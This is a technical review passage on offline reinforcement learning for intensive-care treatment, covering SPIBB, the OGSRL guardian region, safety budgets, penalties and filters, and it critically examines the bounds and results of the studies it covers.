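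Sharma and colleagues tried the method on intensive care patients with low blood pressure, using records from the Boston hospital that supplied the AI Clinician's training data. They trained on 500 stays and evaluated on 1,000 others, with sixteen combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Because exact measurements rarely repeat, they counted patients within a set distance of the current one and required 50 of them. The policy deferred to clinicians more than 95% of the time, so a doctor could realistically review each change. It was the only policy they tested, including those from CQL and SPIBB, with a higher estimated value than the clinicians'. The result does not show how much patients could gain, since nearly all of the treatment was still the clinicians' own.

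Sharma and colleagues also found that SPIBB's worst runs became clearly worse when it had to estimate the behaviour policy, contrary to what Simão and colleagues reported. The two studies used different simulations. Sharma and colleagues' data came from a simulated expert that acted perfectly except in a few states, where it took the worst action 90% of the time. Copying the expert does the most harm in those states. It is not known whether clinicians' errors are concentrated in this way.

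### Four controls on a heart-lung machine

Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues used the SPIBB rule for the constrained policy in their study of 78 children on ECMO. The children had an average age of 4.66 years and an average of 80 hours of records each, and none had congenital heart disease. Every hour, the policy keeps, increases or decreases each of four settings: blood flow through the machine, oxygen flow through it, the fraction of oxygen in its gas, and the oxygen concentration from the ventilator. Very small adjustments count as keeping the setting.

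Physicians set target ranges for eight measurements, including blood pressure, blood gases and lactate, and gave each a weight. The hourly reward is the change in how close the child is to those ranges, plus 5 points for neurological recovery. A first abnormal neurological assessment subtracts 5 points, and new or continuing injury subtracts between 5 and 10.

The program estimates Q from the detailed measurements. To count clinicians' decisions, it sorts the hours into 100 clusters of similar states and tallies the three choices for each control in each cluster. With two-thirds of the children in each training set, an average cluster holds about 42 hours, and clinicians left the controls unchanged in most of those hours. At a threshold of 15, the policy could choose freely between keeping and increasing a setting in an average cluster only if increases made up more than a third of the decisions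 there. Using fewer clusters would raise the counts but would treat less similar children as alike.

The researchers estimated each policy's value with fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate Q-function to predict how that policy would perform. They measured disagreement as the proportion of hours in which the policy's most likely choice differed from what the clinician did. Their Balance Score is the harmonic mean of value and agreement, each rescaled so that the worst result among all the policies, controls and test groups is 0 and the best is 1. The harmonic mean is low if either number is low.

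| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement | Published score | Rescaled on these five averages | With a sixth, very poor policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | −0.18 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Imitation | −4.32 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Threshold 5 | −3.04 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Threshold 10 | −3.56 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Threshold 15 | −3.56 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.89 |

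The recalculated scores in the last two columns show how much the score depends on which policies are compared. If the five averages set the scale, imitation and unconstrained learning both score 0, because each is the worst on one of the two measures. Adding an invented policy with a value of −20 and complete disagreement stretches both scales. Imitation then scores higher than the threshold-5 policy, although neither policy has changed. Including a policy that nobody would use could therefore reverse the published finding that a threshold of 5 gives the best balance.

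The score also counts agreement with clinicians as safety. A policy that never adjusted the controls would agree with clinicians in most hours, including hours when a child urgently needed a change. The score does not distinguish a harmless disagreement about oxygen flow from a dangerous one about blood flow. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with past practice does not establish clinical safety.

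The estimated gain over imitation is also uncertain. The imitation model is a separate classifier, whereas the constrained policies fall back on counts of clinicians' choices in each cluster, and the study does not report the value of following those counts alone. At a threshold of 15, the policy disagrees with clinicians almost as rarely as the imitation model does, yet keeps 0.76 of the 1.28-unit advantage. Some of that advantage may therefore come from the different ways of imitating clinicians rather than from better treatment.

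The researchers also kept only the first 48 hours for children whose neurological assessments stayed normal, but followed children with persistent or worsening injury until their last assessment. All data after 48 hours therefore come from children who had at least one abnormal assessment, so any treatment typical of the third or fourth day will look harmful. Another weakness is that the program counts each control separately, so the policy could recommend reducing blood flow and oxygen in the same hour even if clinicians had often reduced each but never both together.

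### Letting a language model choose the candidates

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, kept their policy close to clinicians' choices without counting cases. Their system, R-LLMC, uses a small language model, Qwen3-4B, trained to predict those choices. The model reads the patient's current measurements as labelled text and gives a probability for each of the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The system samples eight candidates from those probabilities. A separate value model, trained much like implicit Q-learning, makes two estimates of each candidate's value. The system drops candidates whose estimates differ widely, unless that would leave none, and picks the highest-valued of the rest. Another language model writes an explanation afterwards, so the wording cannot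 influence the treatment.

Drawing candidates this way limits the policy less strictly than a count does. Suppose the language model proposed the three choices in the 95-decision example as often as clinicians chose them, and the value model again overrated decreasing the setting. The chance that at least one of eight draws is a decrease is 1 − 0.968⁸, or about 23%. If the two estimates agreed closely enough, R-LLMC would then decrease the setting for 23% of patients based on three cases, whereas SPIBB would keep that share at 3.2%. In general, eight draws can raise a treatment's probability up to eightfold. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's proposals do not guarantee enough recorded cases for every choice.

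Pei and colleagues estimated a value of 0.881 for R-LLMC and 0.667 for clinicians, using 500 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III held out of training and scoring survival as +1 and death as −1. The 95% interval for the difference was 0.091 to 0.300. Taken literally and ignoring the discount, these values would mean a fall in mortality from about 17% to 6%, which is hard to believe for a change in fluid and vasopressor doses. The researchers warn against reading them as changes in mortality.

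Other results from the same estimator give reason for doubt. The language model alone only imitates clinicians, so it should score close to them, but it got −0.108. A version of R-LLMC that ignored differences between the two value estimates got 1.022, above the maximum possible value of 1. Fitted Q-evaluation, a second estimation method, was steadier and gave a smaller gain, 0.685 against 0.567.

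The language model does not seem to be the source of the gain. When Pei and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary numerical model trained to imitate clinicians, choosing among that model's candidates by value also raised the fitted Q-evaluation estimate. They also applied the language model, without retraining, to 571 patients at a Beijing hospital, fitting a new value model and comparing only vasopressor doses. The estimated gain there was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so the policy may have been no better than the clinicians'.

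## Drawing a region of familiar states and treatments

Counting cases requires many patients in the same state. Yan and colleagues describe each sepsis patient by thirteen variables and let both drug doses vary continuously, so hardly any two recorded decisions are identical. Instead of counting cases, they draw a boundary around the recorded decisions. Their method, Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning (OGSRL), was presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025. It uses a classifier, called the *guardian*, to label each combination of state and treatment as inside or outside the boundary.

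Inside the region, the policy may choose whichever treatment has the highest estimated value, however small a share of patients received it. In the two-step example, it could give treatment D to everyone in the good state, which CQL with a heavy penalty would not do. The guardian also excludes unfamiliar patient states. One of the thirteen variables is the total fluid a patient has received so far. After high doses in six windows in a row, that total may be so unusual that even a common dose falls outside the region.

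### Fitting the boundary

Let x stand for the state and the treatment together, a point with fifteen coordinates. In the theoretical version of the guardian, x is inside the region if q(x) ≤ 1, where

q(x) = e(x)ᵀ P e(x)

The list e(x) contains the number 1, the coordinates of x, and all their products up to degree d. P is a square matrix of coefficients that keeps q from being negative.

With d = 1 the region is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. If clinicians give about 1 or 3 units of a drug but never 2, an ellipsoid fits badly because it includes the doses in between. With d = 2 the region can split into two parts. For a single dose x, the function q(x) = 4(x − 1)²(x − 3)² is at most 1 for doses from about 0.78 to 1.29 and from about 2.71 to 3.22, so a dose of 2 is outside the region.

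To fit the region, the program solves

minimise log det P⁻¹, leaving at most a share α_c of the recorded decisions outside

A smaller log det P⁻¹ means a tighter region. The allowance α_c lets the program ignore isolated decisions that would otherwise stretch the boundary. With a higher degree d, the boundary can follow the data more closely, but P has many more coefficients: 136 for d = 1, 9,316 for d = 2 and 333,336 for d = 3.

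The polynomial becomes slow to compute with more than about fifty thousand decisions, so Yan and colleagues used kernel density estimation in their experiment instead. This method places a small bump over every recorded decision and adds the bumps up, so the total is high where there are many similar decisions. The program then finds the density threshold that leaves a chosen share α of the recorded decisions below it. They trained on about 11,350 intensive care stays (60% of 18,923), which contain at most 227,000 four-hour windows. With α at 1%, up to 2,270 of the clinicians' decisions would fall outside the region, whether they were good or bad.

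Kernel density estimates can be poor where records are sparse. In *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the estimates bunched into one large spike on medical data, which makes it hard to tell familiar combinations of state and treatment from unfamiliar ones. They compared kernel density with four kinds of neural network that estimate density. Better detection of unfamiliar combinations generally led to better policies where the system responded predictably. Where its response was uncertain, a cautious penalty did better even with a poor density estimate.

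### From expected visits to the chance of leaving

The guardian's output ĝ is 1 outside the region and 0 inside. OGSRL adds up these outputs over a course of treatment and limits the expected total:

E[ ĝ(s₀, a₀) + γĝ(s₁, a₁) + γ²ĝ(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ c

This limits an average number of visits, while a doctor would rather know the chance that a patient ever ends up outside. A union bound connects the two. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so over 20 windows

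Pr(ever outside) ≤ p₀ + p₁ + … + p₁₉

where p₀ is the chance of being outside in the first window, and so on. The discount shrinks the last term most, by a factor of 0.99¹⁹ = 0.826. The undiscounted sum can therefore be at most c / 0.826. To keep the chance of ever leaving below 5%, c has to be 0.05 × 0.826, or about 0.041.

In their Appendix B, Yan and colleagues use the same union bound but set c to 0.05 itself. They argue that if γ is close enough to 1, visits after the last window of interest add enough to the total to offset the discount. But their data cover at most 20 windows, and a course that ends there has no later visits. A policy could then stay inside the region for 19 windows, leave in the last one with probability 6%, and still meet the limit. Lowering the limit to 0.041 corrects this small error.

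A harder problem is that the program calculates the expected total for simulated patients. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for extending the calculation to real patients is heuristic. The argument is somewhat plausible, since the patient model should be fairly accurate while a patient is inside the region. But small errors can add up over 20 windows, and real patients may then leave the region more often than simulated ones.

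The limit is very strict in another respect. Suppose the region leaves out 1% of clinicians' decisions, spread evenly over the 20 windows. The clinicians' expected total is then about 0.18, more than four times the limit, so OGSRL would reject a perfect copy of their policy. It would accept the copy only if the region left out no more than about 0.23% of decisions. The limit is this strict partly because the union bound counts a patient who stays outside the region for 20 windows almost like 20 patients who each leave once.

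Some visits outside the region are also unavoidable, because a patient may arrive in a condition so rare that every treatment is outside the region. If more than 4.1% of patients were like this, no policy could meet the limit.

The guardian can also be part of other methods. Yan and colleagues' version of CQL gives every combination of state and treatment outside the region a large negative value. This discourages the policy from leaving the region but does not estimate the probability that it will.

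### How many records the boundary needs

A limit on visits is only useful if the region is accurate. Theorem 1 concerns the chance that the fitted region extends beyond the true one, meaning the combinations that clinicians' practice really produces:

Pr(fitted region not contained in the true region) ≤ exp( −2N²(α_c − α) )

N is the number of recorded decisions. α is the share of decisions that an ideal region would leave out, and α_c is the share that the fitted region may leave out. α_c must be larger than α. The theorem guarantees that some degree d is high enough, but doesn't provide a way to find it.

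In the May 2025 preprint, the proof in the appendix arrives at a different formula. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average of independent samples is likely to be from its true value. The inequality puts the square on the gap α_c − α, whereas the theorem puts it on N. For 95% confidence, the two formulas require very different amounts of data:

| | Formula in the theorem | Formula in the proof |
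|---|---|---|
| Bound on the chance of failure | exp( −2N²(α_c − α) ) | exp( −2N(α_c − α)² ) |
| Decisions needed for a gap of 0.01 | about 12 | about 15,000 |
| Decisions needed for a gap of 0.0023 | about 26 | about 280,000 |

Twelve decisions are too few because twelve points with fifteen coordinates each always lie on a flat slice that has no volume. The tightest region around them would also have no volume, so practically no new patient would be inside it. The last row matters because a region must leave out at most 0.23% of decisions to accept the clinicians' own policy, and such a region cannot have a gap wider than 0.0023.

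Hoeffding's inequality also requires independent samples, and windows from the same patient are not independent, since someone on a ventilator at noon is probably still on it at four o'clock. If all the windows in a stay counted as one independent sample, the training set would have about 11,350 samples, and the chance of failure at a gap of 0.01 would be 10%. If every window were independent, that chance would be negligible. The effective number of samples is somewhere in between, and no one has estimated it for these data.

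Even the corrected formula depends on a doubtful inference, that the fitted region must lie inside the ideal one because the proof shows it is probably no larger. A smaller region can still extend outside a larger one, so the proof needs a separate argument that the ideal region contains the fitted one.

Corollary 1 combines the accuracy of the region with the limit on visits. If

N > √( log(1/δ) / (2(α_c − α)) )

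then with probability at least 1 − δ − β, a patient treated under the policy stays inside the true region for the whole period. δ is the chance that the region is wrong, and β is the chance that a patient leaves it. With both at 5%, the guarantee is 90%. The sample size comes from the formula in Theorem 1, so the corrected requirement is log(1/δ) / (2(α_c − α)²), again about 15,000 rather than 12 in the example.

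The 90% also combines two kinds of risk. β applies to each patient separately, while δ applies to the whole dataset, so if the program fits the wrong region, the error affects every patient treated under the policy.

### How accurate the values are inside

Staying inside the region is supposed to make the policy's estimated value trustworthy. Theorem 2 limits the difference between the value V̂ calculated with the patient model and the true value V. It assumes that the reward follows a known rule and that kernel density estimation supplies the patient model. With probability at least 1 − 2β − 4δ,

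| V̂ − V | ≤ ε_k + ε_H

ε_k = [ r_max(γ − γ^(H+2)) C / (1 − γ)² ] ( h^ζ + √( log(1/δ) / (N h^(2n+m)) ) )

ε_H = γ^(H+1) (2 − γ) r_max / (1 − γ)²

Here r_max is the largest reward in one window, H is the index of the last window, counting from 0, and h is the width of the bumps. The exponent ζ is at most 1 and depends on how smoothly the densities vary. In the second bracket, the first term is the error from treating different patients as alike, and the second is the error from having too few cases under each bump. Narrower bumps reduce the first error but increase the second.

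The exponent 2n + m is 28 because the patient model has to learn how n = 13 state variables in the next window depend on the same 13 variables and m = 2 doses in the present one. If every variable has a standard deviation of 1 and the bumps are half a unit wide, h²⁸ is about 4 in a billion. With δ at 5% and 227,000 windows, the sample term is then about 60, even if all the windows are independent. The first term is 0.5 if ζ = 1. Reducing the sample term to 0.5 as well would take about 3.2 billion windows. Each further halving of the width would multiply the number of windows needed for the same sample term by 268 million.

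With 227,000 windows, the best width is 0.82, which brings the sum of the two terms down to about 0.88. At that width, patients almost a standard deviation apart count as similar. With γ = 0.99 and 20 windows, the factor in front of this sum is about 1,800 × C × r_max. If r_max is 1, a patient's total discounted reward cannot exceed 18.2, so the theorem's bound is informative only if C is below about 0.01. C is inversely proportional to the lowest density anywhere in the true region, so the guarantee is weaker for a region that includes rarer cases. The proof also assumes that this density is above zero, which Yan and colleagues call a strong assumption in general, but reasonable when the policy avoids areas with extremely few records.

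This is a worst-case calculation, and actual errors may be much smaller. Age, sex and readmission status do not change during a stay, so a more careful analysis could lower the exponent to 25 and the 3.2 billion windows to about 400 million. Other variables overlap; one, for example, is the ratio of two others. The experiment also used a nearest-neighbour patient model to approximate the kernel density model in the theorem. The model's accuracy has to be measured, because the theorem gives no useful error bound for a dataset of this size.

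The other error, ε_H, accounts for what happens after the last guaranteed window. For 20 windows and γ = 0.99, it is about 8,260 × r_max. Its formula includes neither the amount of data nor the limit on visits, although Yan and colleagues suggest that more data and a stricter limit would make it negligible. Lowering γ to 0.8 reduces it to 0.35 × r_max, but the union bound would then require the limit on visits to fall from 0.041 to 0.0007. If treatment actually ends after 20 windows, there are no later rewards, so ε_H can be left out and only ε_k, with its exponent of 28, remains.

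### Who sets the boundary

A program infers the boundary from what clinicians did, and no clinician approves it. Developers choose the variables, the width of the bumps and the share of decisions to leave out. Yan and colleagues describe the inside of the boundary as "clinically validated regions", but they describe the constraint more accurately as a "data-driven proxy for clinical knowledge". They also list as a limitation that the boundary comes from complex statistics rather than transparent medical reasoning, which could make clinicians reluctant to trust it.

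The choice of variables can matter more than the mathematics used to draw the region. Yan and colleagues kept thirteen changing variables that correlated with the SOFA score, including oxygen levels, bilirubin, consciousness and urine output. They did not include blood pressure, although one of the two treatments, a vasopressor, raises it. Two patients with the same thirteen values can have mean arterial pressures of 50 and 85 mmHg. If clinicians often gave a high vasopressor dose to patients like the one at 50 mmHg, the guardian will also accept that dose for the one at 85 mmHg.

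In their conference slides, Yan and colleagues compare the region to a *control-invariant set*, a term from control engineering. From any state in such a set, some action keeps the system inside it. An aircraft in one, for example, can always stay within its safe range. A region fitted to the density of recorded decisions does not necessarily have this property, because a patient may be in a familiar condition from which every available treatment leads to an unfamiliar one. The limit on expected visits makes the policy less likely to bring patients to that point, but does not guarantee that those who reach it can return to familiar conditions.

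### Familiar treatment and safe treatment

The main objection to the guardian is that common treatment is not necessarily safe treatment. Suppose a combination of state and treatment counts as inside the region if the records contain at least 20 similar cases. Of 10,000 patients with a common condition, clinicians gave 9,000 too much fluid out of habit, 50 an outdated drug, and 15 the treatment that would have been best. The guardian accepts the excess fluid and the outdated drug but rejects the best treatment. It also rejects the correct standard treatment for a rare condition with only 30 cases, because only 18 patients received it.

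Fitting the region does not take outcomes into account, so the outdated drug would still be inside it even if all 50 patients who got the drug had died. The policy does not have to recommend that drug, because it chooses among treatments in the region by their estimated value, and a treatment followed by 50 deaths should have a low value. Habitual errors are therefore most dangerous when the reward does not reflect the harm, or when every better treatment is outside the region. Giving repeated fluid to improve blood pressure may be an example of the first problem.

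A related method also rewards the program for choosing familiar combinations of state and treatment. In *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025) used records of patients on heart pumps to learn how quickly to reduce the pump's power. Their program subtracts λ(τ − log p) from the reward, where p is the combination's estimated density, τ is the threshold for log p and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. This term is a penalty when log p is below τ and a bonus when it is above, so a combination ten times as common as the threshold earns a bonus of about 2.3λ. Their 2026 method keeps the penalty but drops the bonus.

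The pump records also show why rarity is ambiguous. Unstable patients rarely received low pump power, presumably because clinicians try to avoid that combination, so it is sensible to keep a policy away from it. But if almost every patient got plenty of support, the records contain little evidence about who could have managed with less, which is what a weaning policy has to learn. Tumay and colleagues added separate terms to the reward rather than relying on density to distinguish these cases. The terms penalised changes of more than two power levels at once and favoured reductions while the patient was stable.

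Yan and colleagues offer two replies to the objection. The first is that clinicians' individual decisions are generally safe, even if they are too focused on the short term to add up to the best course of treatment, so a policy could combine them into a better sequence. This reply works only if the decisions were safe, which is the point in dispute. It also doesn't account for treatments that are safe once but harmful when repeated, although the total-fluid variable helps with that case.

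Yan and colleagues also reply with a second constraint, for cases where the records may contain unsafe treatment. It limits how often patients may fall below set levels of oxygen saturation and urine output, even if the treatment that led there was common. This addresses part of the objection, because it can rule out a habitual error whose harm shows up in one of those measurements. But a second constraint can only remove options, so the best treatment, which only 15 patients received, stays outside the region. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss better strategies that clinicians have not yet tried.

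## Safety limits written by clinicians, and budgets for breaking them

Yan and colleagues add two limits based on medical guidelines to rule out some of the harmful habits that the guardian accepts. A patient's oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen, should be at least 92%. Urine output should be at least 0.5 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per hour, which for a 70 kg patient means 140 millilitres in a four-hour window. Low saturation can deprive tissues of oxygen, and low urine output is an early sign of kidney injury. A reward based on the SOFA score does not enforce either limit, because a policy can get a good total reward even if the patient passes through a dangerous state.

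The limits enter the calculation through a *constrained Markov decision process*. It has the usual states, treatments and rewards, plus a *safety cost*, c, which is charged in any window where the patient or the treatment breaks a limit. The program looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

while keeping, for each limit,

E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ b

The number b is the *safety budget*. Each limit has its own cost and its own budget, so good oxygen levels cannot make up for failing kidneys.

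In an invented example, a strong treatment saves 80% of a group of patients and a mild one saves 70%. Patients average 2 windows with too little urine output on the strong treatment and 0.5 on the mild one. If the budget is an average of 1 such window per patient, with no discount, the best policy within the budget gives the strong treatment to one patient in three, and 73.3% survive. The policy picks that third at random because the record shows no difference between the patients, which would be hard to explain to those given the mild treatment.

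### What an average hides

A policy that gives every patient one unsafe window has the same average number of unsafe windows per patient as one that keeps 95% of patients safe throughout and leaves the other 5% below the limit for all twenty windows. With γ at 0.99, the second policy's discounted average is slightly lower, at 0.91 compared with 1, if the single unsafe windows under the first all come at the start. Without discounting, a budget of 1 allows up to a tenth of patients to have ten unsafe windows each.

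The budget is an average over everyone admitted, so a policy can also meet it when nearly all the unsafe windows occur in one group, such as patients with kidney disease. Separate budgets for each group would help, but someone has to identify the groups beforehand, and each group needs enough patients for a reliable estimate.

Another problem is that breaches differ in severity. If every window below the limit counts as 1 toward the budget, an oxygen saturation of 91% counts as much as one of 70%. Weighting each breach by its shortfall fixes this, but then several slight breaches can add up to the same total as one that could kill the patient.

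A very small budget does protect individual patients. By the union bound used for the guardian, an undiscounted budget of 0.05 means at most 5% of patients ever have an unsafe window. But many sepsis patients may already have low urine output when they arrive, in which case no policy could meet such a budget.

### Tightening the budget to allow for model error

The program calculates the expected safety cost with its patient model, which may be too optimistic. Theorem 3 of Yan and colleagues deals with this by training the policy against a smaller budget, b − ε̄, where

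ε̄ ≥ ε_s + ε_k + ε_H

Here ε_s is the amount by which the training procedure may overshoot its budget. The other two terms, ε_k and ε_H, are the error limits from Theorem 2, with the largest safety cost in one window, c_max, in place of the largest reward. The policy's predicted cost is at most b − ε̄ + ε_s, and its true cost is at most ε_k + ε_H higher than that, so the true cost is at most b. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2β − 4δ, which is 70% if β and δ are both 5%.

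The May 2025 preprint seems to reverse the inequality in its definition of ε_s. Under that definition, a policy is ε_s-safe if its predicted cost differs from the budget by *at least* ε_s in either direction, so a policy with a predicted cost of 5 against a budget of 1 would qualify. The argument works only if the predicted cost exceeds the budget by at most ε_s.

Suppose the overshoot in the example above is at most 0.1 and the model error at most 0.3. Subtracting both from the budget of 1 leaves 0.6 for training. Only one patient in fifteen can then have the strong treatment, and survival falls from 73.3% to 70.7%. If the two bounds added up to more than 0.5, no policy would qualify, because even the mild treatment uses 0.5 of the budget.

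The paper's formulas give a margin far larger than that. For twenty windows, ε_H is about 8,260 × c_max, whereas Yan and colleagues allow each budget to be at most c_max. The tightened budget would be far below zero, which no policy could meet because a safety cost cannot be negative. Even without ε_H, the available records are so few that ε_k would use up the whole budget unless the constant C were below about 0.0006. Theorem 3 therefore gives a good reason to hold back part of the budget, but no usable figure for how much. Developers would have to estimate the margin by checking the patient model against patients it was not trained on.

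The theorem also bounds the reward a policy gives up by ε_r + 2ε_k + 2ε_H. But ε_r is measured against the best policy under the original budget, so it already includes the reward lost by tightening the budget, such as the 2.7 percentage points of survival in the example. The theorem takes that loss as given. It also compares the policy with the best one that meets the safety budgets, even if that one leaves the guardian's region. If the best treatment lies outside the region, the loss could exceed the bound. The paper's abstract makes the more defensible claim that the policy comes close to the best one the data support.

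### Putting a price on unsafe decisions

Unlike a budget, which limits the number of unsafe windows, a penalty sets how much benefit justifies one. Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points for each dangerous decision, on a scale where death and survival are 200 points apart. This in effect allowed such a decision if it raised the chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points.

In the example of the strong and mild treatments, moving a patient from mild to strong gains 20 points on that scale and adds 1.5 unsafe windows, a gain of 13.3 points per added window. Everyone therefore gets the strong treatment if the penalty per unsafe window is below 13.3 points, and the mild one if it is above. No penalty reliably produces the mixture that a budget of 1 allows, so many algorithms for constrained problems keep adjusting the penalty during training, raising it while the policy is over budget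 and lowering it again afterwards. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, consider these algorithms, called Lagrangian methods, unstable and hard to tune.

Festor and colleagues set limits on decisions, whereas OGSRL's limits apply to a patient's measurements. They drew on expert clinicians and the medical literature to describe four situations in which a patient probably got far too much or too little of one of the two drugs. Blood pressures in the table are in mmHg. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

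| Unsafe decision | Patient's condition | Times the condition occurred | How often clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Mean arterial pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | 661 | 53.8% |
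| More than 240 mL of fluid per hour | Mean arterial pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

Overall, clinicians made one of these decisions at 2.2% of the 984,269 decision points. The original AI Clinician would have done so at 2.0%, and the version retrained with the penalty at 1.9%. The original already did better than clinicians in three of the four situations. The difference in the third row of the table was not statistically significant.

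Festor and colleagues present the retrained policy's result as a 12% reduction from the clinicians' rate, from 21,489 unsafe decisions to 18,929. About half of that reduction was there before any retraining. The penalty itself removed 1,150 of the original policy's 20,079 unsafe decisions, or about 6%. (The clinicians' four counts add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the published total. Some decisions may count under two headings, or one of the numbers may be a misprint.)

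A penalty that the researchers described as sufficient to change the policy left most of the unsafe decisions in place. One likely reason is that the AI Clinician recommends the same treatment for every patient in a cluster, and a cluster can include patients on both sides of a blood pressure limit. The retrained policy did recommend low doses of vasopressor more often, perhaps because these doses correct low blood pressure that clinicians had left untreated.

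The penalty lowered the policy's estimated value from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. Taken literally, a value of 99.5 means that almost all patients survive and a value of 0 means that half die, so these figures are a poor guide to how the penalty would affect survival. The study also did not test whether patients did better after decisions it classed as safe.

### No worse than clinicians on any objective

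Satija and colleagues use the clinicians' own performance as the limit, so they don't have to choose a budget. Their version of SPIBB searches for policies that, with high probability, are worse than the clinicians' policy by at most a small margin on every objective. Among these, it picks the one with the highest weighted total across the objectives, using weights that the user supplies.

The program solves a small optimisation problem in each state. It may move probability from one treatment to another only as far as the number of recorded cases allows, and the new mixture must have an estimated value at least as high as the clinicians' on each objective. The clinicians' own policy always meets these conditions, so there is always a solution. Because the conditions apply in every state, the policy cannot offset harm to one kind of patient with benefits to another, as it could under an average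 budget. This protection covers only differences between patients that the states capture.

The drawback is that the policy cannot trade one objective against another. Suppose clinicians gave the strong treatment to 20% of patients, with 72% survival and 0.8 unsafe windows on average. Giving it to more patients would add unsafe windows, and giving it to fewer would lower survival, so only the clinicians' own mix of treatments would pass. The safety standard is also low where clinicians' practice is poor. A policy that left very low blood pressure untreated in 53% of cases would count as safe, because clinicians left it untreated in 53.7%.

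In their sepsis experiment, the second objective was a penalty for rarely recorded treatments, not a medical limit. The program lost 10 points whenever it chose a treatment with fewer than ten recorded cases in that state. The table shows the estimated results on MIMIC-III. The last column is the average number of points lost, so lower is better.

| Policy | Survival score | Points lost for rare treatments |
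|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary learning, survival only | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB, survival only | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Ordinary learning, equal weights | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Multi-objective SPIBB, equal weights | 86.8 | 2.5 |

Ordinary learning with survival as its only goal roughly doubled the use of rare treatments. It recommended vasopressors in 562 of the 722 states where clinicians most often gave none, and more than half of those recommendations were for large doses. Multi-objective SPIBB with equal weights recommended vasopressors in 93 of the 722 states.

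With equal weights, however, ordinary learning did just as well without any safety condition. Oddly, multi-objective SPIBB scored 20 points lower on survival when it maximised survival alone, even though it could in principle have chosen the equal-weights policy, which met both conditions. The difference probably comes from a setting that controls how far the policy may depart from the clinicians', which the researchers tuned on separate data. On these records, the weights and the tuning seem to have mattered at least as much as the safety condition.

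### Budgets that change during treatment

A budget set at admission does not reflect how the patient is doing by the third day. Brahmanage and Kumar add the remaining budget, δ, to the state. Their method permits an action only if the expected safety cost from then on, assuming the safest possible choices afterwards, is at most δ. This minimum cost is written Q_C*(s, a) for a state and action, and V_C*(s) for a state alone.

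The obvious rule is to subtract each cost as it occurs and allow for the discount:

δ′ = (δ − c) / γ

This works if an action always has the same result, but patients' responses vary. Suppose a patient has a budget of 2 unsafe windows left. A treatment causes no unsafe windows immediately, but afterwards half of patients can avoid any more, while the other half will have at least 3 whatever anyone does. The expected minimum is 1.5, which is within the budget, so the treatment is allowed. The patients in the second half will then exceed their budget under any treatment, so none is permitted for them.

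Brahmanage and Kumar use a different rule:

δ′ = V_C*(s′) + ( δ − Q_C*(s, a) ) / γ

Ignoring the discount, a lucky patient's budget falls from 2 to 0.5 and an unlucky patient's rises to 3.5. The average is still 2, and everyone has at least one permitted treatment. Patients who are sicker on arrival also start with a larger budget. This budget would suit a hospital better than a rule that leaves no permitted treatment when a patient gets worse. But it only limits an average, and the patients who do worst are allowed the largest number of unsafe windows.

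The proof assumes that the lowest possible future costs are known. In practice the program estimates them from the records. If a few patients did well by luck, the estimate will be too low and the method will permit too much. Brahmanage and Kumar tested the method on 38 simulated robot and driving tasks and on ship navigation in the Singapore Strait using recorded voyages, but not on any clinical task.

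In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) train a model to imitate recorded actions, given a target reward and a remaining budget. They first discard every recorded course that went over the budget, then relabel the others as if each had started with the full budget. For example, if the budget is 3 and a course had one unsafe window, its label starts at 3 and ends at 2. The model can then learn from all the courses that stayed within the budget, including those that used little of it. The method met its limits on 35 of 38 benchmark tasks, which again were not clinical.

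Discarding courses that exceed the budget would be risky with hospital records. Suppose a treatment leaves half of patients with no unsafe windows and the other half with eight. The average is four, which is over the budget of three. Filtering would leave only the patients with no unsafe windows, so the treatment would look safe. The filtering would also remove many of the sickest patients, for whom a policy most needs evidence.

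### Filtering recommendations at the time of use

All of these methods change how the program learns. A filter leaves the learned policy unchanged and checks each recommendation before anyone acts on it. If a dose breaks a limit, the filter can replace it with a permitted one or withhold the recommendation. It can completely enforce a limit on doses if the measurements it relies on are correct, but it cannot guarantee that a patient's oxygen saturation stays within a limit, because that depends on how the patient responds.

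In a sepsis study of CPQ-IQL, a filter reduced safety violations from 22.88% to 0.41% and changed about 21% of decisions. If changes were independent and equally likely in every window, only about 1.4% of patients would go through eighteen windows without a change. Almost every patient would therefore receive a different course of treatment from the one the original policy would have produced, and an estimate of that policy's value would not apply to it. Researchers have to evaluate the policy and the filter together.

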